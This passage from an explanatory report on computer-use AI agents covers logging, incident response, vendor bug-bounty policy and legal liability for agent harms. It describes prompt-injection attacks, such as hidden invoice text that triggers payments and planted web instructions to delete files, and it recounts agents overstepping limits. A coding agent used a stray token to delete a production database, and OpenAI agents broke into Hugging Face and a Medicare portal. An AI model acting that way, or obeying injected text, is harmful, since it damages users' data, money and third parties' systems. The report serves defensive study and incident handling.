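| Vendor's cloud browser | The vendor's session record | The customer's network and device logs don't show the pages. In ChatGPT, there are no screenshots of steps the user takes over. |
| Desktop control | Screenshots and clicks | A deleted file may appear only as a click in the file manager. |
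| Code in a sandbox | Commands and network connections | Files on a temporary machine disappear with it. |

Administrators can check what the exported log records by giving the agent a small task in each setting, such as opening a test page, changing a test record and deleting a test file. They then look for all three actions. If the deletion is missing, they need another source for it, such as the computer's own file log.

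### The privacy cost of screenshots

Screenshots are often the best evidence of what a computer-use agent saw, but they also record everything else on the screen. In the finance department of 200 people described earlier, employees might give the agent 2,000 tasks a week. If each task takes 30 screenshots, the company would collect 60,000 images a week, some showing salaries, private messages or customers' bank details. Anyone who breaks into the archive can search all of these images, even though the company will review only a tiny share of them.

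OpenAI advises keeping the references and decisions that reviewers need while minimising private content. It says prompts and context can help explain an action but can also create privacy obligations.

A company could keep the text record for a year and screenshots for two weeks, and stop deleting both once somebody reports an incident. Saving only the screenshots from just before and after a change would shrink the archive, but it might lose the evidence of the attack, since the agent may have read the injected text twenty steps earlier. Saving the page's address helps only until the attacker edits the page. For tasks on unfamiliar websites, it seems better to keep all the screenshots for a short time than a few for a long time.

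Logs can also spread an attack to another agent. If a company has a second agent review them, that agent reads the same hostile text as the first, so it should have no tools beyond those for reading the logs and writing a report.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Anthropic asks users to watch for signs that a task is drifting, and for an agent that suddenly discusses unrelated topics or asks for sensitive information unprompted. But Li and colleagues found that people seldom notice a hijacked agent, so an organisation needs other ways of detecting hijacks.

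Administrators can set alerts on the effects of an agent's actions, which work even if nobody recognises the attack itself. Useful triggers include a message with a large attachment to a new recipient, a new mail forwarding rule, a burst of deletions or an upload to an unfamiliar site. A series of blocked actions is also worth reviewing, because the agent may be trying to find a way around the block.

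Vendors can miss serious activity by their own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. Citing people familiar with the investigation, iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI noticed the break-in only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

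OpenAI then searched its older records for similar cases. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data and had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. So OpenAI had kept the evidence but left at least some of it unexamined for months. Customers who ask a vendor what it logs should also ask who examines the logs and how soon.

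### Injections on public web pages

The incidents at OpenAI involved no outside attacker. To find out what attackers are doing, Google searched the public web for planted instructions and published the results in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages, mostly static ones such as blogs, forums and their comments.

Google's researchers first searched for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Gemini to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it was out of place on the page, and people checked the results. The later steps were necessary because most of the phrase matches came from research papers, articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

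Most of the real injections were fairly harmless. Some were pranks that told an AI assistant to change its tone, and some asked it to add useful context to a summary. Others promoted a business over its competitors or told agents to stay away, including one that tried to send them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number aimed to steal data, and several sites included commands to delete the files on the user's machine. Google considered the deletion commands it found unlikely to succeed and saw few advanced attacks.

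The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would roughly triple in a year, but three months is a short basis for a forecast. Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

The study provides only limited support for the finding that attackers are unsophisticated. Its search for known phrases finds crude attacks but misses a page that claims the user has already approved a payment. The archive omits most social media and everything behind a login, and the study doesn't cover email, where an office agent receives messages from many strangers. The study also didn't measure whether any agent obeyed the instructions. It does show that people have begun planting instructions for agents on ordinary sites, and Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated.

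A site may contain injected instructions without its owner's knowledge. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* points out that reviews and comments can contain them too. This applies even to a reputable shop on an allowlist.

### Responding to an incident

OpenAI defines an agent incident as a failure or misuse that causes, or could plausibly cause, an unauthorised effect, so near misses count. It divides incident response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn.

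Suppose the housing association had chosen the broad configuration, in which the agent works in an employee's signed-in browser. The employee finds that a message containing tenants' passport scans was sent to an unknown address.

The employee stops the task at once and doesn't ask the same agent to repair the damage. Abdelwahab warns in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Within minutes, even if some details are missing, the employee tells the administrator what they asked for, when, and what looked wrong. One of them also reports it to the vendor. Anthropic takes these reports by email or through the feedback button in its app.

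The administrator takes over from there:

1. **End the sessions.** This includes scheduled tasks and any other device on which the agent is running.
2. **Revoke the access.** OpenAI stresses that this is a separate step. Ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Because this agent used the employee's own sign-ins, the administrator has to sign the employee out everywhere.
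3. **Preserve the evidence.** The administrator saves the injected email, the agent's session record and the mail service's log before any automatic deletion. Anthropic removes its temporary cloud machines when a session ends, which may destroy evidence, but stopping a leak still comes first.
4. **Look for lasting changes.** An attacker may have altered the agent's memory, created a scheduled task, saved a standing approval, installed a plugin or set up mail forwarding. Any of these could restart the attack after everyone thinks it is over.
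5. **Find out who else is affected.** The administrator searches other mailboxes for the same email and checks whether other agents read it.
6. **Repair and restart.** The administrator restores altered files, and the association warns the tenants, whose scans nobody can call back. The agent should return only with narrower access.

OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority so that useful work can continue. This makes sense once responders know how far the problem goes. In the first hour, a broader cut-off seems better because responders usually don't know this yet, and signing an employee back in to a few accounts takes little effort. OpenAI would let automated systems take only containment steps that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or unclear cases to humans.

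A home user has to do most of this alone. The most useful steps are to disconnect the agent's apps, sign out of all sessions, change the password, and check for forwarding rules and scheduled tasks.

The vendor investigates what customers can't see. With the saved email, it can reproduce the attack, check whether the same text reached other customers' agents, and adjust the model, the classifiers or the harness. It should then tell the affected customers what it found and what remains unfixed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its findings, and published a full technical report.

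OpenAI recommends running incident drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Organisations also need to write down in advance who will respond to an incident, how to stop the agent and what conditions must be met before it runs again.

### PocketOS: a token that could delete everything

The deletion of PocketOS's production database, mentioned earlier, happened on Friday 24 April 2026. The company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it met the mismatched credentials. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume and looked for a token. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes.

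The volume turned out to hold the production data. One request to Railway, which hosted it, took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it. When people arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental companies that use PocketOS's software had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers reconstruct the rest from payments, calendars and emails.

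Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported. Abdelwahab, who wrote Railway's account, says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disasters. PocketOS spent more than a day not knowing whether anyone could recover its data, so a hosting company should be able to tell customers quickly whether their data is recoverable.

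Crane blames Cursor because its agent ignored rules against destructive actions, and Railway because every token had full authority. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. All three companies could have prevented the loss. PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it and kept no recent backup of its own with another provider. Cursor relied on instructions that the model could ignore. Railway accepted an irreversible command without asking for confirmation.

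Railway's was the easiest of these to correct for everyone. By 1 May, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), customers had 48 hours to reverse deletions made through its programming interface. Deletions made through the dashboard already had this protection. An agent that deleted the volume through the dashboard would therefore have made a reversible mistake, so this case is an exception to the general advice to prefer direct connections rather than operate the screen.

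Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain its actions afterwards produces a plausible explanation that may not be true. An investigator can learn much more from the saved command and token. But even from those, Railway couldn't have recognized at the time that anything was wrong, because the request looked like one from any automated script.

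### The Medicare portal: 84 days without notice

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an evaluation, without the usual safeguards of a public product. It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

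| Australian date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old agent runs. |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff see the email in a daily check. |
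| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline at 6 pm. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear about it. |

The break-in happened on 18 June in OpenAI's time zone, 84 days before the email. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the incident for about the first 55 days, then knew for the remaining 29 without telling the agency.

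The flaw was serious even though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to the company's email, the agent could make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. Anyone else who discovered the flaw could have done the same until the agency closed the portal.

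Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", Information Age reports. He was right to change his mind, because two sentences about the flaw would have been enough for the agency to take the portal offline, even without knowing why the agent had acted as it did.

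OpenAI has since promised immediate notice and regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that OpenAI's framework for publishing such incidents puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". An unfixed flaw is a good reason to delay publication, but it is also a reason to tell the system's owner sooner.

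Part of the difficulty may have been classifying the event. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but regarded another case of misbehaviour as a research finding. A researcher who records an interesting failure may never think to contact the website's owner. A rule would avoid this: if an agent has entered someone else's system without permission, the security team contacts the owner, however the event is classified.

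Services Australia was slow too. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency took more than five days to shut the portal. This delay was a small part of the roughly 88 days the flaw stayed open after the break-in, but an attacker can do a lot in five days. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the intrusion by itself. An organisation with a public address for security reports needs someone who checks it more than once a day and can recognise an urgent message among the hoaxes.

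In November, the Australian government accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

PocketOS's agent sent a command to a programming interface, and OpenAI's agent sent instructions through the Medicare portal's public reporting interface. Neither incident involved an outside attacker or injected instructions, and the accounts don't describe either agent as operating a screen. Both incidents are still relevant to computer-use agents, which can also find a stray token in an open file or probe a website's form.

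### Product vulnerability or user error?

When a hidden instruction hijacks an agent, the vendor may treat the incident as a flaw in the product or as the result of a user giving the agent too much access. The choice affects who investigates, whether the person who reported it gets a reward and whether other customers hear about it. The Security Boulevard article criticized some vendors for treating injection as outside their responsibility.

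OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, including OpenAI's browser agents, and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. To qualify, an attack must work at least 50% of the time.

A threshold saves investigators from chasing flukes, since a model can respond differently to the same text. But 50% is very high for this kind of attack. If planted text hijacks one agent in 50 and 5,000 agents read the page, the attacker hijacks about 100 agents with a success rate of only 2%. It would make more sense to ask for a fixed number of attempts and a count of how many succeeded, and to accept a lower rate when the harm is severe.

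OpenAI has a separate policy for assigning CVE numbers, which identify software flaws in a public catalogue. The policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities" and gives jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses as examples. The examples don't include injection, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers a hijacked browser agent. Administrators use the catalogue to find out which of their products need an update, so they may never hear about a flaw that has no entry.

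The best argument for leaving injection out of a catalogue of flaws is that such a catalogue assumes flaws can be fixed. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". A vendor may block one version of an attack and soon face a reworded one, so an entry marked "fixed" could mislead customers more than no entry. A vendor could avoid this by publishing the attack's success rate before and after the change, and by testing reworded versions as well.

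The argument for blaming the user is that they consented to the risk. Anthropic warns users about prompt injection, lets them limit Claude's access, and tells them that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases and scheduled tasks. A user who connects a bank account after reading those warnings has taken a known risk. But users can't see instructions hidden in white text on a white page, and vendors sell browser agents to read unfamiliar pages. Calling an attack user error also gives the vendor less reason to fix the weakness that allowed it.

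The dispute is easier to resolve if investigators ask which control failed. If an injected instruction gets the agent onto a blocked site or past a required approval, the vendor's enforcement has failed, and the vendor should handle it like any other vulnerability, with a report date and a fix. If the agent stays within its permissions but follows a stranger's instructions, the weakness is in the model. The vendor should still accept the report and measure how well the attack works, although it may not be able to promise a complete fix.

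The term "user error" is fair when someone ignores a clear warning or approves an action whose harmful effect the prompt plainly shows. It doesn't fit the employee who approved the forged supplier's account number, because no prompt could have exposed the number as false.

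## Who answers for harm under contracts and law

An incident raises three separate questions: who could have prevented the harm, who bears the loss, and who must report it. A vendor may have been best placed to prevent the loss but have excluded liability for it, leaving the loss with someone who had no control. The duty to report may fall on someone else. Most of the relevant statutes predate computer-use agents, and very few courts have applied them to one.

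### What the vendors' terms say

Anthropic tells Cowork users that they "remain responsible for all actions", including for following other websites' terms, even a ban on automated access. OpenAI places responsibility on the person or organisation that deployed the agent. For agents used at work, Anthropic's wording suggests that the employee is responsible, while OpenAI's mostly points to the employer.

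Both statements come from guidance, not from a contract, and neither specifies to whom the user is responsible. A contract between the vendor and the user can decide which of them bears a loss, but it can't remove the rights of someone who never agreed to it, such as the gym member whose place on a waiting list Andrew's agent cancelled.

The contracts limit what a customer can recover. In their 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered the service "as is", without promising that it would work correctly. OpenAI capped its liability at $100 or the fees the user had paid over 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's cap was the same, except that it counted six months of fees. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Both companies revise their terms often, so the current terms may differ.

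Business terms also disclaimed most warranties, but they usually capped liability at 12 months' fees, which gives large customers a higher limit. A company with 200 users at $30 a month each would have a cap of $72,000. Both vendors offered business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims by outsiders. It mainly concerned intellectual property, so it wouldn't help a company whose agent sent money or customer records to a stranger.

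A disclaimer can't exclude all liability, and the limits vary by country. Under California law, a company can't contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, or a consumer's basic rights over the quality of paid digital content. Under EU law, standard terms that are seriously unfair to consumers don't bind them. Business customers get much less protection, so they have more reason to negotiate before they sign.

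### Does the agent's purchase bind the user?

In the United States, the main law on this question is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. As Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains, the act applies only if both parties agreed to deal electronically, but their conduct can show that they did.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. According to Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, a party may prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. The Act's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool of the person using it, so a user can't normally get out of a purchase by saying the software clicked the button. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* warns that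 shops may still be unable to enforce some of these purchases. For example, it is unclear whether a shop that shows its returns policy only to an agent has disclosed it to the consumer.

Commentators tend to overstate how far UETA protects users from errors. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) says section 10(2) lets customers reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error. Captain Compliance's *Your AI Just Bought Something. Now What?*, a vendor's blog post, applies the section to the agent's own mistakes.

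Section 10(2) covers only an individual's own error in dealing with another party's electronic agent. For example, a shopper might type 100 instead of 10 into a shop's automated ordering system that never shows a confirmation page. The shopper can cancel if they report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and haven't benefited from them. If the shopper's own agent orders 100 by mistake, section 10(2) doesn't apply, because the shopper made no error and the agent doesn't belong to the shop. The ordinary law of mistake applies instead, and it is much less generous to the shopper. Captain Compliance is right that terms of service can't waive the section 10(2) right, but a shopper whose own agent made the mistake doesn't have that right.

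Nobody has settled what happens when an injected instruction causes an agent to make a purchase. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* examines when a user's earlier delegation, combined with what the agent later does, counts as legally sufficient assent. An innocent shop can argue that the user chose the tool, gave it a payment method and should bear the risk that someone would trick it. The user can reply that the order was the attacker's act, much like one placed with a stolen password. The user's argument seems stronger the less the purchase has to do with the assigned task. If the shop planted the instruction itself, it should not be able to enforce the sale, because it obtained the order by fraud.

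### When money leaves the account

Payment law asks a different question, which is whether the user authorised the payment. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a US law firm's analysis, considers disputes between users and their banks largely settled, mostly in the banks' favour. The rules depend on the type of payment:

- For transfers from a consumer's bank account, Regulation E presumes authorisation if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions.
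- For consumer credit cards, Regulation Z asks whether whoever made the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions, but the consumer can still dispute goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed.
- For commercial payment orders and wire transfers, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. This holds even if nobody authorised the payment.

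Goodwin doesn't discuss injection, and its conclusion may be less certain in that case. A consumer could argue that the attacker made the transfer and never received any credentials from her. Regulation E protects people whose credentials a thief obtains by fraud. But an injected instruction makes an agent that already holds the credentials use them, so a bank would probably argue that the presumption still applies.

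The law on disputes between users and agent providers is much less settled. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within the user's stated limits but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never mentioned connection times but could reasonably argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. No statute resolves this, so a court would look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and which records exist.

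Visa requires providers of agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce the limits of the delegation and keep records. Following these rules may protect a provider from Visa's penalties, but customers can still sue. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* predicts that every participant will try to pass such losses to another. Goodwin says merchants usually bear the losses in card disputes. Large merchants can use contracts to shift this risk to the agent platform, an option most small merchants don't have.

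### Can a user let an agent into a site that forbids it?

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity AI has tested this more directly than any other case. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer. Its agent, the Assistant, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the page. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents, as Amazon said its Conditions of Use required.

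Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, notes that the court sharply distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorisation. In the court's view, Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission, regardless of what the customers wanted.

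On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that ban. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the CFAA applies to a person or company that accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is only a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

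The court decided the case on access and never reached authorisation, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, so the ruling doesn't establish that a user's permission overrides a site's ban. It left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms with customers, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. A user who sends an agent to a site that forbids agents may therefore breach their contract with the site, even if the vendor breaks no anti-hacking law. The site's operator is more likely to block the agent or close the user's account than to sue.

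The result also depends on where the agent runs. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns developers that agents carry more risk when they don't use the user's computer as a relay. A cloud browser contacts the website from the vendor's machine, so the vendor would find it harder to argue that only the user gained access.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then relied more heavily on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse, stating in a notice that an unauthorised agent violated terms its customers had accepted. Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

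On 1 December, the district judge dismissed parts of that complaint but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). No court has yet given a final judgment on the merits.

Prompt injection would complicate the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. If hidden text sends an agent into a part of a site the user never meant to open, the user hasn't intentionally accessed that part, and the agent isn't a person under the statute. The attacker is the obvious defendant but may be impossible to find.

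### Duties and product liability in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which put AI systems on the market under their own name, and on deployers, which use them professionally. In this report's terms, the provider is usually the vendor or developer, and the deployer is usually the deploying organisation. Someone who uses an agent privately is neither a provider nor a deployer.

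Most of the EU AI Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as recruitment, evaluating staff and credit scoring. An office agent that files invoices or books travel isn't high-risk, but it probably becomes so if a personnel department uses it to rank job applicants. The department's organisation may then legally become the agent's provider, because the Act gives that role to anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. Few personnel managers are likely to expect that using an agent to sort CVs could have this effect.

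Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. They must also report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. The provider must report these incidents too, normally within 15 days. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

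Some duties also apply to the models and agents used for ordinary office work. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Providers of AI systems that deal directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This could affect an agent that answers a company's email.

Victims can claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act. Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products, including software, placed on the market after that date. A victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer withholds evidence a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability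 by contract.

These rules suit injection cases fairly well. An attacker's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability, although a victim's own carelessness can. A vendor also couldn't easily claim that the weakness was unknowable, since vendors warn customers about it. Its better argument would be that no agent resists every attack, so the public isn't entitled to expect one that does. No court has decided whether an agent that follows an injected instruction is defective.

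The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property, and lost data that they didn't use professionally. Businesses can't claim, and purely financial losses don't qualify. If a hijacked agent deletes someone's family photos, the owner may recover the cost of restoring them under the directive, but probably not €900 that the agent sent to a thief.

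### Who must report an incident

When a hijacked agent exposes personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the main duty on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the earlier example of tenants' passport scans, that is the housing association, even if the vendor's model made the mistake. The association must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, as it probably is with passport scans, the association must also tell the tenants without undue delay.

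A vendor that handles the data on the association's behalf must inform the association of a breach without undue delay. The association also needs this duty in the contract, with a named contact and a deadline in hours, or it may learn of the breach too late to help anyone. US states have their own breach laws with different deadlines. None of these rules covers every agent incident. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records, so a duty based on personal data might not have required OpenAI to report sooner.

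Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of software and connected devices to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a working injection attack on a browser extension could qualify. A vendor might dispute this, as some do when researchers report injection flaws. A service that runs entirely in the vendor's cloud may fall outside the Act.

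### One injected payment, for a consumer and for an employee

Suppose two people in the United States each ask a browser agent to pay a plumber's invoice. Each invoice contains hidden instructions to make a second payment to a stranger, and the agent follows them. One person is a consumer on a $20-a-month plan, and she loses $900 from her bank account. The other works for a company that pays $30 a month for each of its 200 users, and the company loses $9,000.

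The same parties could have prevented both losses, but that doesn't determine who pays for them. The vendor could have trained the model better or required approval for each payment. The bank could have held a first payment to an unknown recipient. The consumer could have kept the agent away from her bank, and an administrator at the company could have done the same for everyone there.

| Question | Consumer | Employee's company | Settled or argued? |
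|---|---|---|---|
| Does the thief owe the money? | Yes | Yes | Settled, but of little use if nobody can find the thief |
| Must the bank repay it? | Regulation E presumes that she authorised the agent's payments. | Probably not, if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith. | The rules are settled. Whether the consumer's presumption covers an injected payment is open to argument. |
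| Must the vendor repay it? | Under the 2025 terms, at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic | The $72,000 cap exceeds the loss, but the company must first show a breach. | Argued |
| Must anyone notify a regulator? | Not the consumer | Not for the payment alone. If the agent also exposed personal data, breach laws may apply. | Mostly settled, but the rules vary by state and industry |

The consumer should tell her bank immediately, because Regulation E's limits on her loss depend on how quickly she reports it. She can argue that she authorised one payment and an attacker caused the other. This seems the fairer view, but a bank can respond that she gave the agent her credentials. To recover from the vendor, she would have to show that the product fell short of what the law requires and that the cap doesn't apply, which is a lot of work to recover $900. She would have been in a stronger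 position with a credit card, because she could at least have disputed the charge on the ground that the stranger had delivered nothing.

The company has a higher liability cap in its contract but a weaker claim to reimbursement from its bank. The company can argue that the vendor advertised safeguards that failed, but the vendor will point to its warnings about prompt injection and to the company's decision to let an agent make payments. The intellectual property indemnity doesn't apply.

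The employee who started the task probably won't have to repay the $9,000 if the mistake was honest. California, for instance, generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. Anthropic's statement that users remain responsible for Claude's actions doesn't change this, because it is vendor guidance, not an agreement between the employee and the employer. An employee who connected a personal agent to the company's bank account against a clear ban would be in a much worse position and could, at a minimum, be fired.
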